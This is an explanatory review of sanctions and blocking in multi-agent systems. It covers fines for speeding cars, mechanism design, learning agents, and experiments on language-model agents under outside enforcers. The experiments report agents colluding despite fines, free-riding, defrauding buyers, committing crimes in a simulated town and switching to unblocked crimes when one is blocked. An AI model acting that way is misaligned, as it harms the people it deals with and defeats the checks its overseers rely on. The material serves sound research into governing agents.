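In *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019) simulate drivers, some of whom will pay a fine to speed if it is small enough. The drivers circulate on a two-lane ring road and can choose a speed of 3, 8 or 15 metres per second. "Cautious" drivers prefer to drive slowly. The others prefer to drive fast, and to do so "brave rich" drivers will pay up to 2, "brave middle class" drivers up to 1, and "brave poor" drivers nothing.

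Dell'Anna and colleagues used three populations. In one, the four types were equally common. In the others, 75% of the cars were either cautious or brave and rich, with the rest divided equally among the remaining types. The cars' preferences imply the following shares that would choose to break the speed limit at each fine:

| Fine | Equal mix | Mostly cautious | Mostly brave and rich |
|---|---|---|---|
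| 0 | 75% | 25% | 92% |
| 1 | 50% | 17% | 83% |
| 2 | 25% | 8% | 75% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When most cars are rich, raising the fine from 0 to 2 has little effect, but raising it from 2 to 3 stops all voluntary speeding. An operator that tried a moderate increase and saw no improvement might wrongly conclude that fines do not work. The simulation charged a speeding car only once per lap, which makes the fine very similar to a toll.

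Putting a price on breaking a norm is acceptable where money can make up for the harm. If a seller's warehouse burns down, it is better for the seller to pay and the buyer to receive a refund than for the seller to find replacement goods at ten times the cost. A harm-based fine permits only this kind of violation. The address rule is different because no payment makes an address private again, and the operator may not know what a third party would pay for it. If the fine is modest, an agent could profit by selling the address and paying the fine.

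The operator can make repeated violations more expensive, so that paying once does not give an agent permission to keep violating the norm. Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge study incentives like this, which depend on the history of play. They represent the incentives as finite-state machines, so the enforcer needs only a limited memory of what each agent has done. With a three-state machine, the operator could fine a seller 60 for its first missing parcel and 120 for its second, and remove the seller for a third.

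Grossi and colleagues warn that if sanctions are too high, nothing remains to prevent an agent that has committed one violation from committing more. Suppose the operator takes the seller's whole deposit as soon as order 17 is late. The seller then saves 30 by never shipping. To give the seller a reason to ship late rather than never, the operator must fine it at least 30 more for never shipping than for shipping late, even if detection is perfect. The operator must therefore take only part of the deposit when the deadline passes.

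### Designing norms for self-interested agents

The deterrence condition covers one agent at a time, but in many systems, what an agent gains by breaking a rule depends on what the others do, as when two sellers can keep prices high only if both cooperate. Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that deals with this problem. A designer chooses the rules of a game so that players pursuing their own interests bring about the result the designer wants. *Norm-based mechanism design* (Bulling and Dastani, 2016) applies this approach to norms and sanctions.

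They had set out the main definitions in an earlier conference paper, *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design* (Bulling and Dastani):

- The environment is a set of states. In each state all agents act at once, and their combined actions determine the next state.
- An agent's preferences are a list of temporal-logic formulas, each with a number. The value of a run to the agent is the number beside the first formula on the list that the run satisfies.
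- A normative behaviour function gives, for each possible combination of preferences, a formula that describes the runs the designer wants.
- A norm set consists of counts-as rules and sanction rules, as in the programming language of Dastani, Grossi and colleagues.

A norm set implements the designer's wishes if every Nash equilibrium of the resulting game leads to a desired run, no matter which of the considered preferences the agents have. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

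Suppose order 17 brings in 100 and shipping costs 30. The seller's list could be:

1. "I never ship and never receive a fine", worth 100.
2. "I ship", worth 70.
3. Any other run, worth 0.

Without norms, the seller does best by keeping the goods. When the designer adds the market's rules for fining late sellers, keeping the goods leads to a run worth 0 to the seller, so the seller ships and the norm set succeeds. If the seller valued keeping the goods and paying the fine at 80, the same norm set would fail. The size of the fine affects the outcome only through the agents' preferences, and every violation is detected in the model, so the model has no counterpart to p and q.

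Requiring every equilibrium to be good is a strict test. In related work on taxes in games, described by Hyland and colleagues, Wooldridge and others asked only whether a tax could produce at least one equilibrium that meets the designer's objective. The agents might then settle on a different equilibrium that doesn't. Bulling and Dastani's conference definition also has a gap, because a norm set passes automatically if the game has no equilibrium in the simple strategies they consider.

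Checking a norm set is hard because the number of strategies grows quickly. An agent with two actions in each of 20 states has about a million strategies, and two such agents have about a trillion combinations. For every combination, the designer must show either that the run is acceptable or that some agent would gain by switching strategies. This "for every combination there is a switch" pattern places the problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of problem classes that starts with NP. Specifically, checking is Π₂ᴾ-complete.

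A norm set is suitable if, for every bad combination, at least one agent would switch. Deciding whether any such set exists is Σ₃ᴾ-complete, one level higher than checking a given set. No known method solves either problem quickly in all cases. The simple formula is usually enough for a rule like the shipping norm, where each order can be treated separately.

Bulling and Dastani acknowledge that their norm sets are unrealistically powerful, because a sanction can change almost any fact that the agents care about. They suggest limiting which facts sanctions can change. In a market, for example, the operator could change the seller's deposit but not its wealth outside the market. With this restriction, agents that do not respond to norms can be represented as agents whose preferences depend only on facts that sanctions cannot change.

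### Adjusting fines while the system runs

An operator rarely knows in advance what its agents will pay to break a rule, or how much compliance the system needs. Dell'Anna and colleagues therefore adjust the fine using data from the running system. On their ring road, the city council wants short trips and few halted cars. It can set a different fine for each of four situations, which differ in the number of cars (40 or 100) and whether there is an obstacle.

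The mechanism uses a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different events depend on each other. For each situation, it learns how often the council achieves its objectives when cars obey the speed limit and when they do not. The overall probability of success is

P(success) = P(success if obeyed) × P(obeyed) + P(success if violated) × P(violated).

If this probability is too low, one of two strategies selects a new fine. "Synergy" uses only the direction of the change needed. It selects the nearest untried fine that should reduce violations if obedience helps, or increase them if obedience hurts. "Sensitivity" also estimates how much the violation rate has to change, and uses the cars' known preferences to choose a fine that should produce that change.

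Suppose the probability of success is 0.9 when cars obey the limit and 0.5 when they do not, and the council wants an overall probability of 0.8. With no fine and equal numbers of each type of car, 75% of cars violate the limit and the probability of success is 0.6. To reach 0.8, the violation rate must fall to 25%, which requires a fine of 2 according to the table of preferences. The sensitivity method sets the fine to 2 immediately, while the synergy method sets it to 1 first.

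The council can set one of four fines in each of four situations, which gives 4⁴ = 256 combinations. Dell'Anna and colleagues compared their strategies with three search methods that ignored what the network had learned. They tested two speed limits with each of the three populations and started the search from every combination.

| Search method | Average steps to a good combination |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 4.98 |
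| Synergy | 14.73 |
| Uninformed, 10 nearest combinations | 31.48 |
| Uninformed, 20 nearest combinations | 36.25 |
| Uninformed, wide neighbourhood | 209.44 |

The uninformed methods averaged 92.39 steps, but the slowest of them accounts for most of that figure. Sensitivity was about six times as fast as the best uninformed method, and synergy was about twice as fast. Synergy did badly in one case, with mostly cautious cars and a limit of 3 metres per second, where it needed 50 steps on average, compared with about 29 for the best uninformed method and 14 for sensitivity.

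In that case, only 10 of the 256 combinations were good enough, and none of them produced full compliance in every situation. For example, with few cars and an obstacle on the road, between 9% and 17% of cars had to break the limit. The speed limit was evidently too low, and some speeding improved the traffic. A fine that stops every violation is therefore right only if the norm is right. Dell'Anna and colleagues note that some norms don't achieve their purpose even when everyone obeys them.

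The method would be harder to use in an open market. It assumes perfect monitors, a single norm and agents whose willingness to pay is known, and the simulated cars respond to a new fine immediately. Each step also requires testing a fine on real sellers for long enough to measure its effect, so even five steps could take months. *Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems* (Dell’Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2020) uses an estimate of the agents' preferences. An operator could more plausibly obtain this, for instance by observing how many sellers still break the rule at each fine.

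## Do learning agents and language-model agents respond to sanctions?

The cars in Dell'Anna and colleagues' simulation respond to a new fine immediately, because each car compares the fine with the fixed amount it is willing to pay to speed. An agent without this built-in comparison has to learn the penalty for a violation. A reinforcement learner, a program that adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward, learns it by trial and error, while an agent built on a language model usually learns it by reading.

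### Learning from fines by trial and error

A simple reinforcement learner keeps an estimate of what each action earns. After each order, it moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the actual result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate),

where α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a sale brings in 100 and shipping costs 30. Before enforcement begins, a seller has learned that keeping the goods earns 100 and shipping them earns 70, so it never ships. The operator then introduces a fine of 80 and detects every violation. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the first fine lowers the seller's estimate for keeping the goods from 100 to 92. After the fifth, the estimate is about 67, which is below the 70 for shipping, so the seller starts to ship. It has learned this without any representation of the rule, just as it would learn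 to avoid an expensive carrier.

But five buyers have lost their goods in the meantime, and the next new seller will have to learn the same lesson. The example is also favourable, because the fine is certain, immediate and easy to connect to its cause.

If fines are rare, learning becomes slow and erratic. Suppose the operator detects only 5% of violations and sets the fine at 1,000, for an average of 50 per violation. This should deter a risk-neutral seller that knows these figures. However, 36% of learners will not have paid a fine after 20 violations. When a learner is fined, its estimate for keeping the goods falls from 100 to 0 in one step. A mistaken fine lowers an honest seller's estimate for shipping from 70 to −30, so the seller may stop shipping. Random checks with large fines are therefore much less suitable for learners than the deterrence condition suggests.

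Late fines deter learners much less than immediate ones because learners usually give less weight to later results. If a seller discounts by 1% per step, a fine of 60 that arrives 100 steps after the decision counts as only 22, which is less than the 30 the seller saves by not shipping. The seller also has to work out which of its last 100 actions caused the fine. This credit-assignment problem is especially difficult for the shipping rule because the offence is doing nothing for three days.

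Learning can fail completely if the agent cannot observe its duty. Suppose a seller's program sees its open orders but not which ones the buyers have paid for. Shipping an order costs 30, and 40% of the open orders are paid. The operator detects every violation and charges 60 for each paid order that the seller fails to ship. Never shipping then costs an average of 24 per open order, which is less than the 30 it costs to ship each one. The program therefore learns never to ship, even though the fine is twice the cost of shipping.

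An operator can solve this problem without making the seller norm-aware. MaNEA already announces each new norm instance in an event, so the market could send the seller's program the number of days left to ship each paid order. The seller could then learn that having few days left on an unshipped order predicts a loss.

### Learning from other agents' punishments

An agent can learn a norm with fewer violations of its own if it also learns from other agents' punishments. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) developed this idea at DeepMind. The system has no central enforcer, and an agent can punish any other agent within range by firing a beam at it. Whenever an agent could punish another, punishing counts as disapproval and not punishing counts as approval. All agents receive a record of each choice and of what the agent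 who made it had observed.

Each agent uses the record to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would punish the behaviour it observes. The designers also give each agent a motive to punish whatever its classifier expects the group to punish. If several agents punish the same behaviour early on, the others learn to punish it too, and a chance pattern becomes a norm. In two simulated problems where agents could profit from others' work without contributing, groups with this design free-rode less and earned more per agent. The process can also settle on a norm that serves the group less well than another would have.

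These agents share their sanctions but not their rewards, which would suit a market where rival companies own the sellers. If the operator published every fine with the order's history, a new seller could learn from its competitors' fines before paying any itself. A seller with such a classifier would no longer be entirely norm-unaware, because it would have a learned model of what gets punished.

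Vinitsky and colleagues made violations easy to recognise by having each agent's colour depend on its recent behaviour, so other agents can judge it without having seen what it did. The researchers compare this to meeting a child with chocolate on its face after a cookie has gone missing. A seller that has kept a buyer's money has no such mark unless the operator publishes one.

Punishment can also help learners avoid harm that they would otherwise discover late. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020) simulated agents that gather berries, some of which are poisonous but take time to affect the eater. Learners struggle to connect the illness to the berry. When other agents punish them for eating poisonous berries, the penalty comes sooner than the illness, so they learn more easily to avoid those berries.

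Köster and colleagues then added a taboo on a harmless berry. With this extra rule, agents were faster and more reliable at learning to punish violations and to comply, and they did better in the middle stages of learning. This fits an earlier argument in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) that arbitrary rules can help groups adapt, at least when the rules impose little burden. One likely reason is that extra rules give agents more practice at enforcement. A market with a central enforcer would gain less, because its enforcer already knows how to punish, and each pointless rule would expose honest sellers to more mistaken fines.

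Recent language models still struggle to infer rules from social interaction. In *NormGym* (2026), only 34% of the rules that GPT-5.6 Sol stated were correct or partly correct. Models often found the real norm and then added others that did not exist. Many of the invented rules concerned particular zones or regions, including 41% of those from Claude Opus 5. A seller that pays a fine for a late parcel on a Friday might similarly conclude that the market forbids Friday deliveries. The operator can prevent this by stating the rule and the reason along with the fine.

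### What a sanction can change in a language model

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed while the model works as an agent. The model therefore does not learn from a fine as a reinforcement learner does. A fine can affect its next decision only if the model's input includes information about the fine, and if the model's instructions or existing tendencies lead it to take the loss into account.

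Suppose a seller's software starts a new session of the model for every order. The operator fines the seller for order 17, and the fine appears on an account statement that the model never receives. The model will treat order 18 as it treated order 17. Adding the fine to the model's notes might change this, but perhaps not if the owner has told the model only to maximise sales. The owner can also read the statement and change the instructions.

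An agent that learns about penalties by reading can be deterred before anyone has been punished. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how described penalties affect a model's choices. They generated 10,000 profiles of people, with details such as age, income and drug use, and had a model make a single choice for each profile in three situations, including one where the choice was whether to steal a designer bag. The prompt either left out the penalty or described it at one of six levels, from no consequences to more than seven years in prison.

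In simulations using Qwen2.5-72B and profiles based on one wealthy country, crime fell as penalties rose, reaching zero in all three situations at the fourth penalty level, which for theft meant one to two years in prison. Crime was much higher when the prompt stated that there would be no consequences than when it did not mention punishment. The model seems to act by default as if there is some enforcement, so an operator may do harm by announcing that it does not enforce a rule.

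This experiment is weak evidence about how agents respond to their own penalties. The model was prompted to simulate the decision of a person with a given profile, so the results show how the model predicts people will behave. Those predictions look like stereotypes: when no penalty was mentioned, about 1.2% of the simulated people in that country stole the bag, and all of those who stole it were drug users. Some descriptions also mixed the severity of punishment with its likelihood, for example by including the claim that people rarely get in trouble, so the experiment cannot show which matters more.

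In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues had a DeepSeek model play a profit-seeking company and three workers over four simulated months. When lawmakers raised a fine or closed a loophole, the company moved to a form of exploitation that the law did not yet cover. The workers filed an average of 3.7 lawsuits when the system overturned 70% of rulings that favoured workers, compared with 7 otherwise. These averages come from six runs per setting and vary widely.

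### Fines from an outside enforcer

*Institutional AI* tested fines that had real consequences within a simulated game, although no real money was involved. Each of its two firms could make one of the two products more cheaply. The firms chose how much to produce each round, and prices fell as total output rose. A scale from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) measured how far the firms divided the products between them, based on how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded the competitive level.

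Each firm's model was instructed to maximise long-run profit, and received the results of up to 30 earlier rounds and its own notes. The enforcer used fixed numerical thresholds to detect collusion. It first issued a warning, then fined the firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum fine of $200, and could finally suspend the firm. Firms could earn credits towards a lower fine by behaving competitively for two rounds. Every prompt included a notice of both firms' current status.

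| Average over 90 runs | No governance | Written ban only | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs rated 3 or 4 | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The enforcer reduced collusion in all six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The written ban lowered the collusion rating for two copies of Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40, but raised it for two copies of GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60.

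Deterrence was far from complete. The enforcer issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, or almost five fines per run, and suspended firms 12 times. It rejected another 244 requests for suspension because the evidence had not persisted long enough. Many firms evidently continued to trigger the detector after a warning, even though a fine could take their whole profit for the round.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines, because no condition tested the fines and the notices separately. The notices included advice on how to recover, for instance by producing both products. This advice alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the written ban also included an instruction not to specialise. But the personal warning, record of fines and count of clean rounds in the notices may also have contributed.

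*Punish and Voice* separated these effects in an experiment where people played a public goods game, in which players choose how much to put into a common pot that grows and pays out equally to everyone. One group could punish, another could send messages, and a third could do both. Punishment increased cooperation when players combined it with a message about the norm. A similar experiment with language models would show whether an operator could save money by sending notices and charging smaller fines.

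*Institutional AI* proposes that developers could also use the enforcer's records to train models, rewarding them for profit minus fines. A sanction would then change the model's weights, so a language-model agent would learn from it much as an ordinary reinforcement learner does.

### Agents that pay to punish each other

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined whether language models would enforce norms themselves, without an outside enforcer. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined either a group with sanctions or one without. It then chose how much to put into its group's pot, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. If all seven joined the same group, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it put in, so it earned most by giving nothing.

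Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on each other. One token bought either a reward of 1 or a punishment of 3. The prompt explained the rules but gave the agents no goal.

| Players | Average contribution | Choices to join the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (earlier experiment) | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
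| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They contributed less than the other models, and o1-mini agents gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of cases. One of them explained that giving nothing maximised its own payoff because its group had no means of enforcement. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can make models less cooperative.

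In the paper's table, the three versions of o3-mini differ only in reasoning effort, and the versions that used more effort contributed more. This trend may be chance, because the high-effort version had only one run, as did o1-preview. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning itself causes free-riding.

The results also provide little evidence about the effect of punishment. GPT-4o agents almost always joined the group with sanctions and contributed well over half their tokens, but hardly ever punished anyone. They may have contributed because of the threat of punishment or the rewards, or they might have contributed without either. Since the agents chose their own group, those that joined the one with sanctions may already have been more cooperative.

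### Contracts, mediators and courts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile. It tested six language models on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with prompts that told each model to maximise its own points. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. Each player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

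A contract can change this by making a defector pay the other player. With a payment of 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − 2 = 1, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating against a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2, while mutual defection still earns 1, so cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. Such a contract is a fine that the players set in advance and the defector pays to the victim, with every defection detected.

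A mediator plays on behalf of agents that delegate their move to it. It might cooperate if every agent has delegated and defect otherwise, so an agent can delegate without risking exploitation. For both arrangements, the agents proposed designs and voted for one. The other two arrangements were reputation, in which agents met new partners but could see those partners' history, and repeated play with the same partner.

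| Arrangement | Share of the possible gains from cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 23% |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | 32% |
| Repetition | 59% |
| Mediation | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediation, repetition and the fuller version of reputation can all support full cooperation among rational players, so the large differences in results must come from how the models used these mechanisms. With mediation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each obtained about 86% of the possible gains, while the older GPT-4o obtained 24%. GPT-4o often failed to delegate, and it sometimes picked a move at random to stay unpredictable, even after recognising the better move.

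When more successful models took over a growing share of the population, cooperation rose to about 99% or more under repetition, mediation and contracts. Without any of these arrangements, it fell to 2%. Competition between agents therefore makes good incentives more effective, but it also removes agents that cooperate without them.

Reputation was weak because models, oddly, cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found a related weakness in markets where sellers know more than buyers about what the buyers need, as with car repairs. GPT-5.1 sellers got away with widespread fraud because GPT-5.1 buyers chose mainly by price, so a lower rating would be a poor sanction in such a market.

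*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested similar arrangements in a market with 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could produce one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit, and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of the other two. An agent could accept a trade, reject it, or take the other side's goods and deliver nothing. The agents remembered how their partners had behaved. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added 16 saboteurs that always cheated, the first four after round 50.

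The table gives the average total gain of an honest agent in each condition.

| Arrangement | How it worked | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | both sides delegate, and neither can cheat | 1,556 |
| Choice of partners | agents drop cheats and seek new partners | 1,352 |
| Regulator | outside enforcer warns, fines and suspends | 1,288 |
| None | messages and memory only | 1,209 |
| Contracts | a breach costs 6, paid to the victim | 1,130 |
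| Public reputation | everyone sees a trust score | 1,105 |
| Court | victims pay 1 to file a complaint | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | an agent pays 1 to take 3 from another | 685 |

According to Ng and Shen, agents left it to others to pay for sanctions, and fees discouraged them from going to court. Making a complaint carried a fee of 1. If the complaint succeeded, the guilty party paid 5 and the victim received 3 of it, for a net gain of 2. If it was ruled invalid, the complainant paid another 2, for a total loss of 3. A complaint was therefore worth making only if its chance of success was above 60%. Because trades were publicly recorded, a genuine victim should have been able to expect a chance that high.

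These explanations account for why an arrangement might not help, but not for why it would lower earnings. In the first 50 rounds, before any saboteurs arrived, agents earned 189 with costly sanctions and 206 with the court, compared with 318 with neither. If they had ignored the new options, they should have earned about 318. They may have punished each other for little reason, or the extra instructions may have disrupted their trading.

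Chance may also have played a part, since Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. In a later test of the mediator, they replaced the saboteurs with language-model agents instructed to do damage, and honest agents earned 14% more. They attribute this to the extra trading, but it could also be ordinary variation between runs. If so, the regulator's 7% advantage over no arrangement is weak evidence that it helped. The mediator's 29% advantage is more convincing, especially as mediation also did well in *CoopEval*.

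### Where the results disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Goal in the prompt | Length | Source of sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Corrupted by Reasoning* | none | 15 rounds | other agents |
| *CoopEval* | own points | one round, except with repetition or reputation | contracts |
| *Institutional AI* | long-run profit | many rounds | outside enforcer |
| Ng and Shen | own gain, with no loyalty to others | 200 rounds | varied by condition |

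Studies disagree about whether models without extended reasoning cooperate. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that they generally did, but in *CoopEval* almost all recent models defected without an added arrangement, whether or not they reasoned at length. Newer models may be more self-interested, but this cannot be the whole explanation because both experiments included GPT-4o. It contributed 69% of its tokens in the first experiment but refused to contribute about 80% of the time in *CoopEval*'s public goods game. The *CoopEval* prompt told it to maximise its own points, and it played a single round with no opportunity for rewards. Either difference could matter, and an operator controls neither the goals that owners give their agents nor how long those agents stay in the market.

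Costly sanctions also produced opposite results with the same model. DeepSeek-V3 agents nearly always chose the group with sanctions in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, but did worst with sanctions in the 18-agent market. One token bought a punishment of 3 in both experiments. However, the first gave agents separate tokens for sanctions and let them reward each other, which they did about 20 times as often as they punished. In the market, agents could only punish, and they paid for it from their own earnings. Rewards may therefore explain the apparent success of sanctions in the first experiment. Punishment can still work in some settings. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with repeated donations in which costly punishment helped agents based on one model sustain cooperation.

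Contracts ranked first in *CoopEval*, but in the market they ranked below having no arrangement. In *CoopEval*, the agents agreed on one contract for a simple game in which they would otherwise have defected. The market agents had to negotiate a separate contract for each trade, and completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 without contracts. They also had less to gain from contracts, because long relationships and memory already gave them a reason to deal honestly. They breached 21% of the contracts that came due. The penalty was 6 regardless of the size of the trade, and some breaches may have been accidental, because goods spoiled between rounds.

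The regulator in the market was adapted from the one in *Institutional AI* but achieved much less. In the first 50 rounds, agents earned 318 both with and without it, because the honest agents committed little misconduct for it to deter. In the last 50, when almost half the agents were saboteurs, agents earned 319 with the regulator and 283 without it. The benefit probably came from suspending the saboteurs, since they were programmed always to cheat and fines could not have changed their behaviour.

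An agent built on a language model can be almost unresponsive to sanctions. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, reports against offenders counted when violations could be proved with certainty, but the agent most inclined to offend did not change its behaviour. An operator that cannot deter such an agent has to remove it or make the violation impossible.

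## When is it better to block a violation than to punish it?

Blocking works regardless of what an agent wants or remembers. If the market's mail server blocks any message that contains a buyer's address, the address stays private even if the seller's program does not know the rule, has no deposit and does not learn from experience. The operator also does not have to set a fine.

To block a violation, the enforcer must recognise it before it takes effect and control the route it takes. The mail server cannot stop a seller from passing on the address over a private channel, and a carrier collecting a parcel cannot tell that it is empty. The enforcer can impose a sanction after the evidence appears. If the buyer complains about an empty box a week later, the operator can still take a fine from the seller's deposit.

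Blocking also removes useful exceptions. Suppose sellers may send addresses only to an approved carrier, and that carrier's van breaks down. A seller that faces only a fine could give the address to another courier, ship on time and explain afterwards. If the mail server blocks the message instead, the seller has to ship late unless the operator foresaw the problem.

### What mistaken blocks cost

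A filter makes mistakes, as a monitor does. Suppose sellers send 10,000 messages, of which 100 leak an address. The filter stops 90 of the leaks, but also 198 (2%) of the 9,900 legitimate messages. If each leak does 200 units of harm and each wrongly stopped message does the seller 5 units of harm, the filter prevents 18,000 units and causes 990. If each leak did only 10 units of harm, the filter would prevent 900 units and still cause 990, so the market would be better off without it.

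The operator can refund a mistaken fine, but a wrongly blocked message may already have lost the seller a sale. Holding suspicious messages until a person approves them would avoid some of these losses, but it would delay messages and take staff time.

Measurements from real software suggest that blocking can substantially reduce how many tasks agents complete. *Guardrails Between Agents* cites results for CaMeL, a system that prevents untrusted data from changing what an agent does. Agents with CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in a benchmark, compared with 84% for agents without any defence. With a stricter policy, they solved 67%.

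### How far ahead an enforcer must look

A violation can become unavoidable long before it happens. Suppose a seller has run out of stock and cannot get more, and the market does not allow refunds. If the seller accepts payment for an order, it will miss the delivery deadline whatever it does next. To prevent the violation, the enforcer has to block the payment, even though accepting a payment breaks no rule.

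Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015), in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, study this problem. They describe a system as a set of states with possible moves between them. A guard is a function that takes the sequence of states so far and returns the next states that it allows. Ideally, a guard meets three demands:

- Every run that it allows complies with the norm.
- It allows every run that complies.
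- It always allows at least one next state, so the system never gets stuck.

A guard that meets all three demands enforces the norm perfectly. One that fails only the second still enforces the norm, but it also blocks some harmless behaviour.

One of their examples has the same structure as the seller's situation, with two possible paths:

- offered → paid → waiting → overdue
- offered → declined → closed

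A guard that checks three steps ahead from "offered" finds that payment leads to "overdue", so it allows only "declined". A guard that checks two steps ahead finds only "paid" and "waiting", neither of which breaks the norm, so it allows the payment. After the payment, "overdue" is two steps away, so the guard blocks the only remaining move and the system is stuck. In a real market, time would keep passing and the seller would miss the deadline anyway.

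The guard may have to look very far ahead. If a norm requires that something always hold, the guard has to find a loop of states in which the agents can comply forever. If one exists, the guard can find it within as many steps as the system has states, but a system described by 20 yes-or-no facts can have more than a million states. Alechina and colleagues show that some norms require a lookahead at least as long as the longest path without a repeated state.

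They avoid this search for norms that the guard can check from a state and a fixed number of steps after it. Before the system starts, a program lists the bad states by working backwards:

1. "Overdue" breaks the norm, so it goes on the list.
2. "Waiting" leads only to "overdue", so it goes on the list too.
3. "Paid" leads only to "waiting", so it also goes on the list.
4. "Offered" can lead to "declined", so it stays off.

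The guard then needs to look only one step ahead and reject any state on the list. Building the list takes time roughly proportional to the number of states times the number of moves, which is practical for a small system.

A guard doesn't need a list if the agents can always do nothing without breaking the norm. A seller can always obey the address rule by not sending a message, but waiting doesn't satisfy the shipping rule because it uses up the three days. This is another reason violations of prohibitions are easier to block than violations of obligations.

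### Norms that no guard can enforce perfectly

With enough lookahead, a guard can perfectly enforce any norm whose violation shows up within a finite time. It cannot perfectly enforce an obligation without a deadline, such as "ship eventually", which lets the seller ship on any day but not wait forever. If the guard always allows another day of waiting, the seller may never ship. If it forbids waiting after some day, it also rules out runs in which the seller would have complied by shipping later. A monitor can never report a breach of this norm either, because the seller could still ship later.

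Alechina and colleagues show that a guard can still enforce norms such as "ship eventually" imperfectly, as long as compliance is possible. The guard in effect adds a deadline. It can calculate the smallest number of steps in which every seller able to ship could do so, and require shipment within that time.

These results are proved for a model that differs from an open market in two important ways. The guard needs a complete map of what the agents can do, which a market operator does not have. The guard also enforces an obligation by disabling every move except the required one, but an operator cannot make another company's program act by refusing its other requests.

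The operator can refuse payments to sellers without stock if it has reliable stock information. It can also hold the buyer's money until the carrier scans the parcel. If the goods sell for 100 and shipping costs 30, a seller that ships gains 70, while one that does not ship gains nothing. The seller can still choose not to ship, but it no longer profits from that choice. Honest sellers wait longer for their money, and a seller could still send an empty box.

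### A simulated town with one persistent offender

*Guardrails Between Agents*, published in November 2026, compares blocking with punishment in four studies with 79 main runs. The researchers built a simulated town, CoordX World, from the published prompts and logs of an earlier simulation, Emergence World, where nobody enforced the rules. All ten agents in Emergence World's most violent town, which ran on the language model Grok, died within four days. The new studies used only a later version of Grok, as the hardest case.

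The town had 10 agents, 25 places and 39 tools. Agents could work, talk, vote and propose rules. Four of the tools were crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson. Each living agent took one turn per simulated hour. Agents earned credits by working and spent them on energy, and an agent died after ten hours without energy.

To block crimes, the researchers entered every action in a shared record as a signed entry and checked it against a fixed rule, called a type, before it took effect. The strict type blocked all four crime tools. Other versions allowed each crime up to a limit based on Australian crime rates, multiplied by 1, 10, 30 or 100. In the first study, the researchers ran each condition three times for three simulated days.

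| Condition | Crimes per run | Refused attempts per run | Stable runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 12.3 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Signed record, nothing enforced | 8.7 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| All crimes blocked | 0 | 29.0 | 2 of 3 |
| Budget × 1 | 1.3 | 12.0 | 2 of 3 |
| Budget × 10 | 7.0 | 11.0 | 2 of 3 |
| Budget × 30 | 12.3 | 24.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Budget × 100 | 5.3 | 0 | 1 of 3 |

A run counted as stable if at least five agents survived, a vote passed on the last day and crimes stayed within the budget. The third row shows zero crimes because the type refused every crime, so the result confirms only that the software worked. Signing actions without enforcing anything made no clear difference, since runs varied from 0 to 33 crimes without signatures and from 3 to 20 with them. Stability depended largely on whether agents remembered to recharge, and one run collapsed even though the type had blocked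 all crime.

Blocked agents also switched to substitutes. In one run with a budget of 30 times the normal rate, they used up the allowance for intimidation and moved on to punching. An operator that blocks one harmful act therefore has to consider which other acts would serve the same purpose.

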